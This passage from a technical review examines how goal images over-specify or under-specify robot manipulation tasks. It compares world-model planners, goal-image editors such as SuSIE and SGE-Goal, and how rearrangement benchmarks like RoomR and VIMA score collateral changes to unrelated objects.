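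*Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as separate objects, also checked the goal costs of rival planners on a simulated arm. Those costs tracked the hand's true distance from its goal less closely than Slot-JEPA's cost did, even when they were calculated from camera images taken after the arm had moved. Bad predictions therefore do not fully explain the difference.

### Finding nearby targets in old recordings

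A user will rarely have a demonstration of the exact task, but a world model comes with the recordings that trained it. Graph Anchors, the method that Sakib and colleagues propose, takes its nearby targets from those recordings and leaves both networks unchanged:

1. The software encodes every fifth frame of the recordings. It links frames that follow each other, and also frames from different recordings whose encodings are very close.
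2. It finds the frames most similar to the current view and to the goal image, and the shortest chain of links between them.
3. The planner aims at a frame a few links ahead on that chain, moves, and looks for a new target.

Sakib and colleagues tested LeWorldModel on Push-T, a task in which a disc has to push a T-shaped block into a given position and angle. With goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel's own planner succeeded in 5% of trials and often moved the disc to its goal position without moving the block to its own. When the researchers compared pairs of scenes, the planner's cost was lower for the scene with the better-placed block 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

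Nearby targets alone raised success only to 30%. The chains often jumped between recordings in which the block lay in different places, typically 22 pixels apart, with no recorded push to move it from one place to the other. Sakib and colleagues then counted each jump as three links, which kept the chain within one recording for longer. With targets three links ahead in both cases, this raised success from 30% to 72%. This result is the clearest evidence that matching the arm works when the arm's recorded path carries the object with it. The benefit was smaller for a simulated arm moving a cube, where success reached 39%. In 15 of the 40 cube failures examined, all with the ordinary setting for jumps, the arm never touched the cube.

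A goal that is far away in time causes a separate problem, even when the goal image has no incidental detail. Liu and colleagues prove this with a point that has to follow a curved route. Its position is $(s, s^2)$, its goal is at $s = 2$, and it can increase $s$ by at most 0.625 before planning again. At $s = -1.5$ the squared distance to the goal is about 15.3. Moving forward along the route raises this to more than 20 before it starts to fall, so a planner that looks only one short move ahead never moves, even with perfect predictions. In their Push-T trials, replacing the final goal with a nearby recorded frame raised the success rate from 2.3% to 69.5%.

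*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) similarly concludes from sixteen Meta-World tasks that a target guides the planner only if it lies close to the end of the trajectory the model predicts. In recordings of real robots, the useful range was no greater than in simulation. A planner given a distant goal image may therefore fail only because of the distance, so such failures are weak evidence of over-specification.

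Using old recordings would not solve the problem of an outdated goal photograph. Graph Anchors finds the recorded frame most similar to the goal image by comparing whole encodings. If the lamp is on in the photograph, the closest match might be a frame with the lamp on and the mug in a different place. Sakib and colleagues took their test goals from unused recordings made in the same simulator, so this problem did not come up.

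### Changed backgrounds and moving dots

Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, tested how well planning survives changes that have no effect on the task. Their main test was a maze in which a ball has to roll to a target. They recoloured the background, or added two coloured dots that drifted through the maze without touching the ball. Each condition had 50 episodes, and the success rates correspond to these numbers of successes:

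| Scene | DINO-WM | DINO-WM trained with varied backgrounds | JEPA-Bisim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 40 | 41 | 39 |
| Slightly changed background | 36 | 41 | 40 |
| Colour gradient | 30 | 41 | 38 |
| Large colour change | 28 | 34 | 43 |
| Large colour gradient | 24 | 32 | 39 |
| Moving dots | 39 | 41 | 41 |

DINO-WM succeeded in one fewer episode with the dots and 16 fewer with the strongest background change. This fits a planning objective that averages over patches, since a new background alters most of the picture and a dot alters very little. Varying the background in 40% of the training data protected the planner against mild changes, but less well against a strong gradient unlike those it had trained on.

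The dots sometimes reduce planning success. On Push-T, with only 1,000 training samples, moving distractors cut DINO-WM's successes from 24 in 50 attempts to 6, while JEPA-Bisim's fell only from 18 to 15.

JEPA-Bisim adds a small network that shortens each patch's 384 numbers to 32. For two recorded scenes with shortened encodings $w$ and $w'$, training pushes towards

$$\|w - w'\| = \gamma\,\|T(w,a) - T(w',a')\|,$$

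where $T$ predicts the next encoding, $a$ and $a'$ are the actions taken in the two recordings, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1. The idea, known as bisimulation, is that two scenes should have similar encodings if they develop in similar ways. A difference in wall colour is as large after the action as before it, so the two sides can agree only if that difference shrinks towards zero.

By itself, this rule would be satisfied if every scene had the same encoding. Toso and colleagues prevent that by forcing the encodings to stay spread out, except along the direction in which they vary most. They exempt that direction because it mainly reflected the background in the encoders they examined, though they acknowledge that this may not hold everywhere. In a tabletop scene where an arm fills half the picture, the largest variation might well come from the arm. The method also has no information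 about what the user wants. It would tend to discard the colour of the wall but would probably keep the position of the book, because the book moves when the arm pushes it.

### Distractors that look like the target

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, made the distractors harder to ignore. They cut moving objects out of some recordings, recoloured them and pasted them into others, giving nine versions of each scene with zero to eight distractors. The distractors were extra balls in the two-room task and extra T-shaped blocks in Push-T. The task, the actions and the path of the real target were the same in every version.

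One response is to train on scenes with as many distractors as the robot will face. The table compares success rates for this approach and for training on clean scenes. DINOv2-WM, a comparison model, uses unmodified DINOv2 features, and ConfigWM is Shen and colleagues' proposed method.

| Task and model | No distractors | One, clean training | One, matched training | Eight, clean training | Eight, matched training |
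|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms, LeWorldModel | 100 | 73 | 64 | 50 | 41 |
| Two rooms, DINOv2-WM | 98 | 47 | 93 | 41 | 53 |
| Two rooms, ConfigWM | 97 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 94 |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 81 | 22 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Push-T, DINOv2-WM | 59 | 12 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Push-T, ConfigWM | 49 | 41 | 47 | 37 | 36 |

Matched training, in which the model trains with distractors, nearly restored DINOv2-WM's performance with one extra ball in the two-room task. It didn't help the same model on Push-T, and it made LeWorldModel perform worse with one distractor in both tasks. Training with distractors doesn't teach a model which of several similar blocks matters.

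ConfigWM gets that information from a short written query, such as "red ball". Its encoder learns to turn the crowded image and the query into the encoding of a matching image without the other balls. The planner encodes the current view and the goal image with the same query, then uses the ordinary distance between the two encodings. With eight distractors, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its clean success rate, averaged over three tasks, while the other models kept 42.0%.

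This comparison is hard to interpret for the third task, in which an arm moves a cube. A random policy succeeds 53% of the time, which is already about two-thirds of LeWorldModel's clean score of 81%. The distractors in this task were whole extra scenes laid out in a grid, so adding them also made the relevant scene smaller. With any distractors present, the ordinary models did about as well as random actions.

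Unlike the others, ConfigWM also had an encoder trained on pairs of crowded and clean images at every level of distraction, from a collection of 57 million. This includes the rows marked as clean training, where only the later parts of the model saw clean scenes alone. A better test of the query is to change nothing else. When Shen and colleagues named a different object in the scene, average success fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of random actions, so the planner's goal depended on the query. Such filtering may also reduce performance on clean scenes, since ConfigWM succeeded in 49% of clean Push-T trials and LeWorldModel in 81%.

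A user could name the mug in the same way and leave out the book. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* found that a system that accepts a target pose doesn't need a goal image at all. But an encoder that removes the book from the goal image also removes it from the current view, so the planner can't predict that the arm will hit it. The tests could not reveal this danger because the distractors existed only in the images. The robot could neither bump into them nor move them to match the goal image, which makes them more like the lamp than the book.

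### When distractors spoil the predictions

The distractor studies don't isolate the cost function as the tests with a perfect simulator did, because their success rates also depend on how well the planner encodes an unfamiliar background and predicts from it. When the goal image shows the old background, the mismatch adds to the cost of every candidate. Putting the new background in the goal image removes much of that mismatch, but the predictor still has to work with patches unlike any in its training data.

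Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that distractors degrade the encodings themselves, before the planner compares them. Like Sakib and colleagues, they fitted linear readouts to the encodings to recover quantities such as the target's position. As the number of distractors rose from zero to eight, the average correlation with the true values fell by 0.497 for the ordinary models and by 0.005 for ConfigWM. In Meta-World, the features still contained the object's position, so a better cost function could use it. Here the ordinary models' encodings had lost much of the information, and changing the weights in the distance would not recover it.

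All of these planning trials used simulators with simple, clean images. Shen and colleagues also trained versions of their encoder on real photographs, using an image editor to add irrelevant objects. Classifiers were then worse at picking out the added objects from the encodings, but about as good as before at picking out the relevant ones. No robot planned with these encoders, so the result provides little evidence about whether one would move the right object on a real table.

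Developers may not notice when a distractor has damaged a predictor. *Dueling World Models* (2026) reports that prediction error, as usually measured, can keep falling while the model stops representing what actions do, because the distractors' own motion is easy to predict. In the video game Freeway, choosing the version with the lowest error selected such a model in 17 of 36 training runs. The paper proposes separating the effect of an action from whatever happens regardless of it, which cancels out distractors that move on their own. This method fails when a distractor's movement depends on what the robot does, which would be true of the book if the arm had bumped it in the training recordings.

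## Experiments that mask, edit or generate the goal image

Researchers can test whether a detail matters by changing what the goal contains and checking whether the robot behaves differently. Shen and colleagues did this by naming a different object in their planner's query. Other groups have subtracted the current view from the goal image, marked one object in the goal image, replaced the image with a target position or had an image editor draw a new goal image. Each method needs a way to decide which details matter, which may be a person's choice, an object detector's output or whatever moved in the training recordings.

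### Subtracting the current view

In a fresh goal image, most incidental details look the same as they do in the current camera view, so subtracting one picture from the other removes them. Groth, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Goal-Conditioned End-to-End Visuomotor Control for Versatile Skill Primitives*, built a controller called GEECO on this idea. It uses dynamic images, which are weighted sums of video frames that other researchers had developed for recognising actions. With only two frames, the current view $I_t$ and the goal image $I_T$, the weights are $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives

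$$\tfrac{1}{2}(I_T - I_t).$$

A lamp that is on in both the current image and the goal image does not appear in the difference between them. The mug appears twice, at its current position and at its goal position, and the arm also appears if its pose differs. Nobody has to label the relevant object, because anything that differs counts as part of the goal.

The researchers recorded 4,000 simulated demonstrations of an arm picking up a small cube and placing it on a pad, and used the last frame of each as its goal image. They compared three versions of the controller. The first encoded the two pictures separately and subtracted the features, the second used the difference image, and the third also compressed the last four camera frames into an image of recent motion. After training, they added clutter to the tabletop or replaced the background with a looping video of rainbow colours. The table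 shows how often each version placed the right cube on the right pad in 1,000 trials.

| Version | Original scene | Cluttered table | Flickering background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracted features | 33.7% | 15.8% | 0.0% |
| Difference image | 61.4% | 20.7% | 26.5% |
| Difference and motion images | 46.3% | 32.6% | 19.3% |

With the flickering background, the first version reached the cube in only 0.5% of trials, and Groth and colleagues describe it as "chasing after flickering colour patterns". The other two versions reached the cube in more than 93%. All three also received the ordinary camera image, flicker included, so the first version probably failed because of how it compared that image with the goal. Cancellation can't fully explain why the other two still reached the cube, since a background that keeps changing doesn't cancel.

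Clutter cut the success rate of the version with the difference image by two-thirds, and that of the version with subtracted features by about half. The difference image still had the higher rate in the cluttered scene because it had started from a much higher one. Only the version with the motion image held up fairly well, so information about the arm's recent movement may have helped more with clutter than the form of the goal did.

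In training, every goal image came from the same recording as the current view, so the controller never learned to distinguish the requested change from other differences in an outdated goal image.

### A policy that copies the viewpoint

Marking the target in the goal image does not always stop a policy from reproducing the rest of the picture. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) found a clear case in the video game Minecraft, where an agent has a first-person view and must find and use objects. ROCKET-2, an earlier policy for the game, receives a goal image with a mask over the target. Its training goals come from the same recordings as the actions it learns to imitate, as in hindsight relabelling.

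Seo and Yoon fine-tuned ROCKET-2 on their own recordings and then changed only the goal image. Some images showed the target from close by. Others came from far away in the same world, so that reproducing the view and reaching the target would take the agent to different places. A third group showed the same kind of target in a different world. The table gives the success rates of ROCKET-2 and Attacca, the researchers' own policy, over 100 runs for each combination.

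| Policy | Same world, close | Same world, far | Different world |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCKET-2 | 75% | 24% | 30% |
| Attacca | 89% | 89% | 81% |

In one run, the goal image showed diamond ore from a distance. ROCKET-2 found the ore and walked up to it, but then backed away until its view matched the image and stopped there without mining anything. It reproduced the image's viewing distance, an incidental detail, instead of completing the task.

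This experiment is close to the one missing from the robot trials, because it kept the same policy and changed only the goal. In this run the policy had identified the distant target correctly, although a distant target is smaller and could be harder to recognise. ROCKET-2 failed differently when the goal came from a different world. It found the ore, then lost track of it and walked past, so the low success rate in that column isn't evidence of copying.

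The mask marks the target, but nothing in ROCKET-2's training taught it to ignore the other pixels. In every recording, the goal image showed a place the player had reached, so moving towards that view matched the player's actions. Attacca removes this shortcut by pairing each recording with a masked image of the same kind of target from another world. Copying the view can't lead the agent to the target in its own world, so it must learn to look for the object. Bousmalis and colleagues had earlier weakened the link between goal image and recording by taking goal images from other successful attempts.

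Attacca's higher success rates don't measure the effect of this change alone, because the policy also learned to outline the target in its current view and to predict whether it should be searching, approaching or interacting.

A picture from another world also gives less information. It shows the agent what kind of object to look for, and a separate label specifies whether to mine, hunt or place blocks. Neither could specify where on the tray a robot should put the mug, and specifying a position is often the reason for using a picture.

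Seo and Yoon counted an episode as a clean success only if the agent never interacted with the wrong kind of object. Attacca achieved this in 39% to 47.5% of episodes on three short tasks, about twice as often as the best alternative. The share of interactions that involved the right kind of object was 58% with Attacca and 57% with ROCKET-2 for placing blocks, 78% and 74% for mining, and 73% and 56% for hunting. Attacca therefore finished its tasks much more often, but it was much more selective about what it touched only when hunting.

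### Masks from object detectors

A robot can also receive, as its goal, only a mask showing where the target is now instead of a picture of the finished scene. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a person chooses the target, a detector finds its pixels again at every step, and the software adds the resulting mask to the camera image.

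The mask can supply the reward as well. The camera sits near the robot's hand, so the target fills more of the image as the hand approaches. If $R'$ is the fraction of the image that the mask covers, the reward is

$$R = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-10R'}} - 1.$$

The reward is about 0.24 when the target covers 5% of the picture and about 0.76 when it covers 20%. The lamp and the book affect the reward only if they block the camera's view of the target.

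In simulation, two kinds of robot arm had to reach one of three to five objects on a table. Policies given masks succeeded in 99.9% of trials, including trials with objects absent from training, and policies given the target's true position succeeded in about 99%. Policies given a photograph of the target, a code number or an encoded description learned poorly.

This is weaker evidence against goal images than it appears, because the photographs were close-ups of the target object and did not show the finished scene. They contained few incidental details, so over-specification is unlikely to explain the poor results. The policy probably did worse because it had to work out which object on the table matched the photograph, whereas the mask already identified that object. The masking method also depends on the detector. When a real arm learned to reach objects from scratch, it did much better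 with one pretrained detector than with another.

Masks had a smaller effect in *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (Ko, Chan and colleagues, 2025), where the software compared pictures for a different purpose. The system plans by generating a short video of the task. If the plan fails, it generates new candidates and picks the one that looks least like the plans that have already failed. An irrelevant change in the background can make two identical plans look different, so the researchers randomly altered the backgrounds and tested whether isolating the relevant regions with masks helped.

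When the system compared raw pixels, cutting out these regions reduced the average number of new plans needed from 4.89 to 4.53 for sliding a brick, and from 1.79 to 1.65 for opening a box. With features from a pretrained image network, the average barely changed for the brick (5.56 to 5.54) and stayed at 1.65 for the box, perhaps because the features were already less sensitive to the background. The gain with raw pixels is also small enough to be chance, since the standard error for sliding the brick was 0.26 in the main experiment. The system was comparing plans with earlier failures, so these results only suggest how a mask might affect a comparison with a goal image.

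### Completing a target pose from the current scene

The small network, $m$, that completes a target pose in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* learns from pairs of moments in the same recording. From the encoding of the earlier scene, $z_t$, and the target's position $k$ steps later, $c_{t+k}$, the network has to predict the encoding of the later scene. Training minimises

$$\|m(c_{t+k}, z_t) - z_{t+k}\|^2.$$

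The user supplies the position they want, and the network produces a goal that the planner can treat like an encoded observation. The researchers decide in advance which coordinates the user has to give. They chose only the cube's position for moving a cube, but for pushing a T-shaped block they also included the position of the disc that does the pushing, so that goal still specifies where the robot should finish.

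These completed goals worked as well as full observations. The current scene mattered only in the cube task, where leaving it out lowered success by 0.8, 4.4, 7.2 and 10.4 percentage points in the four combinations of world model and network. The largest drop was from 82.4% to 72.0%, while random actions succeed 46% of the time.

Averaging explains part of that loss. If the arm could be in several places when the cube reaches its target, a network that minimises squared error predicts the average of the possible encodings, which may not correspond to any real scene. A network that instead samples one possible encoding lost only 4.4 points with the same world model.

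The same procedure would probably fill in the book's position correctly if the arm rarely moved the book in the training recordings, because the best prediction would then be that the book stays where it is. If the arm often knocked the book, the network might predict a goal in which the book had moved. None of the four simulated tasks included an unrelated object, so the results don't show which would happen.

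Another advantage of a target pose over an observation of the goal is that sensor noise can't corrupt it. When the researchers added noise to or removed points from both the goal observation and the current one, success was 6% lower on average than when they corrupted only the current one.

### Drawing the goal from the current view

A goal image made by editing the current camera view shows the book and the lamp as they are now, provided the editor changes only what it is instructed to change.

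Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*, introduced an early system of this kind, SuSIE. They took an editor that already followed written instructions and trained it further on videos of robots and of people handling objects. For each training example, the editor received one frame and a description of the task, and had to produce a frame from slightly later in the same video. A separate policy learned to reach such nearby frames from robot recordings. The two then work in a loop:

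1. The editor draws a subgoal, which is a picture of how the scene should look a short time from now.
2. The policy spends a fixed number of steps trying to reach it.
3. The camera takes a new picture, and the editor draws the next subgoal from that.

The arm's pose in these pictures matters because it can show the robot how to grasp an object. Sakib and colleagues found a similar benefit when they gave their planner a nearby frame instead of the final scene. Black and colleagues add that a robot usually needs to attend to only one object or the arm to reach a nearby subgoal. On real tasks with unfamiliar objects and distractors, SuSIE did better than all the earlier methods they tested, including a language-conditioned model with 55 billion parameters. They compared whole systems, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of updating the goal image.

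Image editors make mistakes that a camera doesn't, such as changing the background, inventing an object or moving the wrong one. *GHIL-Glue* (2024) uses a classifier to reject subgoals that don't advance the instruction, and trains both the policy and the classifier on altered images so that they tolerate visual flaws in the remaining subgoals. Together, the two measures improved performance by more than the sum of their separate effects. Because such a classifier checks for progress, it could still accept an image in which the mug is closer to the tray but the book has also moved.

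π0.7 also receives generated images as subgoals, and its developer, Physical Intelligence, can use a world model to produce them while the robot is working.

A generated goal image can sometimes work as well as a real one. In *FoAM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on real goal images and another on generated ones, then tested each with the kind of image it was trained on. On a real arm putting fruit and vegetables in a bowl, the policy with generated images succeeded in 20 of 40 runs and the other in 16, a difference well within chance. However, when the instruction was to put a test tube in the second hole of a rack, the image editor sometimes drew the tube in the first or third, so a policy that followed the image perfectly would fail the task.

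Liu and colleagues also found tasks that even a perfect goal image doesn't fully specify. If an object belongs inside a closed locker, for example, the image can't show which shelf it should be on. Adding a written instruction to the goal image raised success from 39% to 81% on a group of simulated block tasks where different instructions could lead to the same final picture. But on four tasks with unfamiliar colours, it lowered success from 45% to 11%. The full method, which also trains the policy to predict the goal image, reached 91% on the block tasks and 66% on the unfamiliar colours.

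### SGE-Goal: deciding first where the object will go

SGE-Goal, the method in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, tries to prevent editing mistakes by deciding where the picture may change before drawing anything. It works in three stages:

1. Pretrained detectors find the objects named in the instruction and outline them in the current image. This is the initial mask.
2. A fine-tuned image model predicts where those objects will be after the task and draws a second mask there.
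3. Another fine-tuned model draws the goal image from the current image, the instruction and both masks.

The third model's training includes a penalty for changing anything outside the two masks. If $I_o$ is the original image, $\hat{I}_e$ the edited one and $M$ the area covered by either mask, the penalty is proportional to

$$\|(\hat{I}_e - I_o) \odot (1 - M)\|^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. A new shadow on the wall adds to the penalty, while a mug that disappears from its old place and appears on the tray does not.

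The training examples come from robot videos, without human labels. Software tracks every object, measures how far each one moved, and sorts them into moving and stationary groups. The masks cover the moving group and the arm. Movement in the recording therefore determines which objects matter during training, while the instruction determines this during use. A book that the arm nudged slightly would probably fall into the stationary group, and the penalty would then encourage the editor to leave it in its original place, even though it has moved in the recorded final frame.

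The researchers compared editors by keeping two trained policies fixed and changing only the source of the goal images. They ran most tests in CALVIN, a simulated tabletop where the robot had to complete one task or a chain of up to five, and others in SIMPLER-Bridge, a simulator designed to predict results on a real arm. The table shows success rates for some of the editors. FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 are open image editors that the researchers fine-tuned for SGE-Goal.

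| Source of goal image | First policy, one task | First policy, five tasks | Second policy, one task | SIMPLER-Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real final image | 73.6% | not run | 39.0% | not run |
| SGE-Goal with FLUX.1 | 73.1% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 8.3% |
| SGE-Goal with FLUX.2 | 71.8% | 17.3% | 22.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 63.3% | 4.4% | 13.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 60.2% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
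| SuSIE | 55.8% | 1.0% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| FLUX.1 without fine-tuning | 50.3% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

The first policy also received the written instruction, and it succeeded in 59.0% of single tasks with the instruction alone. Adding goal images from SuSIE or the unmodified FLUX.1 lowered its success below this rate. On chains of five tasks, it succeeded only 0.2% of the time with the instruction alone, and even the weaker images improved on that slightly.

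Chains are harder partly because each generated goal is the starting image for the next edit, so an invented object or a shifted background can persist and get worse. If each task succeeded independently at the single-task rate, the robot would complete all five tasks in a chain about 21% of the time with SGE-Goal's FLUX.1 version and 10% with Gemini's images. The actual rates were 31% and 4%, which fits the researchers' explanation that errors accumulate faster with a general-purpose editor. Chaining edits is also a severe test for SuSIE, which normally generates several subgoals within a task and starts each one from a new camera image.

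The SIMPLER-Bridge results don't establish which editor is best, because each rate comes from only 96 episodes. Gemini succeeded in 12 of them and the better version of SGE-Goal in 10.

The researchers also scored the goal images on 15 qualities and compared the scores with the policies' success in CALVIN. Scores for choosing the right object and putting it in the right place had rank correlations with success of about 0.9, where 1 means the rankings agree exactly. For photorealism, the correlation was 0.25 with the first policy's success and 0.07 with the second's. Scores for editing artefacts and overall image quality also predicted success weakly at best. Gemini and GPT ranked highest for image quality, but those rankings are a poor guide to which editor a robot should use.

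These correlations make it less clear that incidental details are what mislead the policies. They cover only nine sources of goal images, but they suggest that goal images fail mostly because they specify the wrong object or the wrong place. Odd textures and slightly wrong lighting seem to matter much less, at least for policies trained by imitation.

Tests that removed parts of SGE-Goal suggest the same conclusion. Without the final mask, the FLUX.1 version's success on single tasks fell from 73.1% to 60.1%. Without either mask, it fell to 50.7%, about the same as without any fine-tuning. The editor uses the final mask to place the object, and the mask also defines the area where changes aren't penalized. The experiment doesn't separate these two functions, so it can't show how much of the gain came from keeping the background unchanged.

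The researchers acknowledge that SGE-Goal can disturb neighbouring objects more than an editor that changes very little. They measured whether the robot completed its tasks, so a picture that moved the book slightly would have lowered the score only if it led the robot to fail.

### What the robot can no longer notice

If a goal mask leaves out the book, the robot isn't penalized for disturbing it, as the earlier example showed. The same problem can occur without a mask if the software keeps redrawing the goal from the current view.

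Suppose the arm pushes the book aside on its way to the mug. SuSIE generates its next subgoal from an image taken after the book has moved, so the new goal shows the book in the wrong place. The software no longer has a record of the earlier arrangement to compare with. A target pose completed from the current scene would have the same problem if the network predicted it again after the book moved. The table shows how each kind of goal would treat the book. These predictions are based on how the methods work, because none of the studies tested this.

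| Kind of goal | Would it still show where the book was at the start? |
|---|---|
| Difference from a fresh, fixed goal image, as in GEECO | Yes, because a displaced book would appear in the difference |
| Masked image from another world, as in Attacca | No |
| Mask of the target's current position | No |
| Target pose, completed once at the start | Yes, if the encoding represents the book accurately |
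| Subgoals redrawn from the current view, as in SuSIE | Only until the next redraw |
| One edited image per task, as in SGE-Goal | Yes, if the editor left the book in place |

Even when the answer is yes, the robot may not act on the information. GEECO's controller learned from demonstrations that followed a successful plan, so it had little chance to learn what to do when an unrelated object appeared in the difference image halfway through a task. A planner that compares whole scenes would at least add a penalty for the displaced book.

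Keeping the first goal image also has a drawback. If the user picks up the book while the robot is working, the image becomes outdated, and a planner would score better by putting the book back. Redrawing the goal would incorporate the user's change, but also any change the robot made by accident. To treat them differently, the software would need to track what the arm had touched.

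## Rearrangement benchmarks and changes nobody asked for

A benchmark is a shared set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare robots built by different groups. Rearrangement benchmarks often use pictures to show the robot the required scene. If the robot moves an object that the user didn't care about, the scoring rule determines whether the move is an error, has no effect on the score, or is required.

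To see how much the rules differ, suppose the table in the mug task also has a phone on it. The user put it there this morning, so it isn't in yesterday's photograph. The book is in the photograph, but in a different place from where it is today. The user still wants only the mug moved.

### A separate test for harm

Batra and colleagues propose scoring a robot by the percentage of tests it passes on objects that belong to the task. A robot that disturbs unrelated objects fails a separate yes-or-no test, called "do no harm", and scores zero. The simplest version of this test checks that every unrelated object ends up close to where it started.

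Scoring depends only on the designer's list of task objects, not on the photograph. If the list includes only the mug, a robot that delivers it and leaves the phone alone scores 100%. A robot scores zero if it also pushes the phone aside, takes it off the table, or moves the book to match the photograph.

The designer can relax the test for objects that may safely move, or tighten it by measuring the forces on an object. A force limit would catch a robot that hits the phone hard without moving it far. Batra and colleagues would keep some test details secret, because working out the goal from the instruction is part of the task. A robot with only the photograph would have to work out that the book should stay where it is.

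### Restoring a whole room

*Visual Room Rearrangement* (Weihs, Deitke and colleagues, 2021) turned the proposal into a benchmark called RoomR, with 6,000 tasks in 120 simulated rooms. A simulated robot first explores a room in its goal state. The software then moves, opens or closes up to five objects, and the robot has to restore the room. In an easier version, the robot receives pictures of both its current view and the same view in the goal state at every step.

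The strictest measure is success, which requires every object in the room to be in its goal state. A second measure gives partial credit. Let $M_{\text{start}}$ be the set of misplaced objects at the start and $M_{\text{end}}$ the set at the end. The score is

$$1 - \frac{|M_{\text{end}}|}{|M_{\text{start}}|},$$

but it drops to zero if $M_{\text{end}}$ contains any object that was not in $M_{\text{start}}$. A robot that restores four of five objects scores 0.8, and one that also displaces a vase scores 0.

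The software treats a movable object as correctly placed if the box around it and the box around its goal position overlap by at least one half, where overlap is the volume the boxes share divided by the total volume they cover. For a phone 15 cm long that slides $d$ cm along its length, the overlap is $(15-d)/(15+d)$, which falls to one half at $d = 5$. So the robot could push the phone up to 5 cm without penalty. It could also move an already misplaced object to another wrong place without penalty, because that object was already in $M_{\text{start}}$.

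RoomR can't represent a phone that is missing from the goal, because every object has a place in the goal state. The robot must leave the phone alone if it is already in its goal position, and otherwise move it there. It must also move the book, which differs from the goal state. The software creates the starting scene by changing selected objects in the goal scene, so every difference between the two is part of the task, and the goal is never out of date the way yesterday's photograph is.

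### Ignoring whatever the picture leaves out

*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced a robot model and a benchmark of 17 simulated tabletop tasks whose instructions mix words and pictures. One instruction is "Rearrange to this", followed by a picture of a scene. The objects in the picture are the targets, and the robot succeeds if they match the picture. Any other object on the table is a distractor whose final position doesn't affect the result.

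The phone is a distractor under this rule, so the robot can leave it, push it aside or remove it. The book is in the photograph, so it is a target and the robot has to move it. Neither object matters to the user, and the rule treats them differently only because the book was on the table yesterday.

Sometimes the robot has to move a distractor. The benchmark's software places some distractors where a target has to go, with a probability that the designers set. If the phone lay on the mug's spot on the tray, the robot could succeed only by moving the phone. Under the strict form of the test by Batra and colleagues, no robot could succeed in this scene, because any robot that moved the phone far enough to make room would score zero. A designer would have to exempt the phone or count it as part of the task.

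In a second task, the robot must rearrange the scene and then restore it. Success again depends only on the targets. A robot that moved the phone off the tray, delivered the mug and then returned the mug would pass without putting the phone back, though the user would probably not consider the table restored.

The same benchmark does penalise some changes to distractors. In a sweeping task, the robot fails if it sweeps any distractor into the target region, but the rule allows distractors to end up anywhere else on the table.

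### Clearing away whatever the picture leaves out

By contrast, the robot arm in *Grasp, See, and Place* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) would fail if it left the phone on the table. It receives a colour and depth image of the goal scene and compares the objects in it with those on the table. Within 30 pick-and-place moves, it must put every object from the image within 5 cm of its goal position and take every other object out of the workspace.

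The robot learned to clear such objects first by imitating demonstrations, before practising with rewards. The researchers generated the demonstrations with a simple program that removes everything absent from the goal image, then moves objects whose goal positions are free, and then deals with objects that block one another. In our example, the program would start by removing the phone.

The test scenes with extra objects started with 9 to 13 objects, of which the goal image showed 4 to 8. When objects only had to slide and turn on the table, the robot completed 91.7% of simulated cases with familiar objects and 76.7% with new ones. When objects could also tip into other orientations, the rates were 84.6% and 70.0%. In each completed case, the robot had removed every object not in the goal image.

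Clearing the table also took extra moves. In three of the four comparisons, completed cases with extra objects averaged between 5.7 and 9.2 more moves than those without them, and in the fourth they averaged 1.0 more. This work is useful if the extra objects are rubbish, but if one of them is a phone that the user put down for a moment, the robot has spent the time on a collateral change.

*Trial-Oriented Visual Rearrangement* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger set of simulated rooms in which a new object sometimes appears after the robot has seen the goal state. The robot has to find and remove it. The paper's example is empty bottles that somebody left behind, which it makes sense to remove.

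Their method compares the shapes in the current room with those it recorded earlier. If a new shape matches nothing that has gone missing elsewhere, the software favours an action called "Throwout". It then checks whether the action worked:

$$\Delta C = \|\Delta P_t\| - \|\Delta P_{t+1}\|,$$

where $\|\Delta P_t\|$ is the number of measured points at which the room differs from the goal state before the action, and $\|\Delta P_{t+1}\|$ is the number afterwards. The action counts as effective if the difference falls by more than a set threshold, which was 50 points in most of their experiments. Throwing out a phone would reduce the difference just as throwing out a bottle does, so the check can't distinguish between them.

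### The phone under each rule

The table assumes the robot has put the mug on the tray and treated the book as the rule requires. For RoomR, it also assumes the phone's goal position is where it lies now.

| Rule | Phone left alone | Phone pushed 10 cm | Phone taken off the table | Must the book match the photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batra and colleagues, with only the mug as a task object | Full score | Zero | Zero | No, moving it gives zero |
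| RoomR | Success | Failure | Failure | Yes |
| VIMA, rearranging | Success | Success | Success | Yes |
| *Grasp, See, and Place* | Failure | Failure | Success | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues, rooms with new objects | Failure | Failure | Success | Yes |

The user would accept only the first outcome for the phone and want the book left alone. Only the first rule matches the user's wishes on both points, because it uses a list of task objects instead of treating the whole goal state as the request. The other rules are reasonable for their own benchmarks, where the designers created the goals and intended every difference. They become a problem when a developer uses a high score as evidence that a robot will handle an ordinary photograph well.

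### What the scores reveal about disturbance

The first results on RoomR were very low. Weihs and colleagues' best method succeeded in 3.2% of test tasks in the easier version and averaged 8.9% for partial credit. In the version where the robot had to remember the goal state, the best figures were 0.3% and 1.4%. A hand-written program with full information about the room succeeded in 83.4% of tasks, so the low scores were not due to the success rule.

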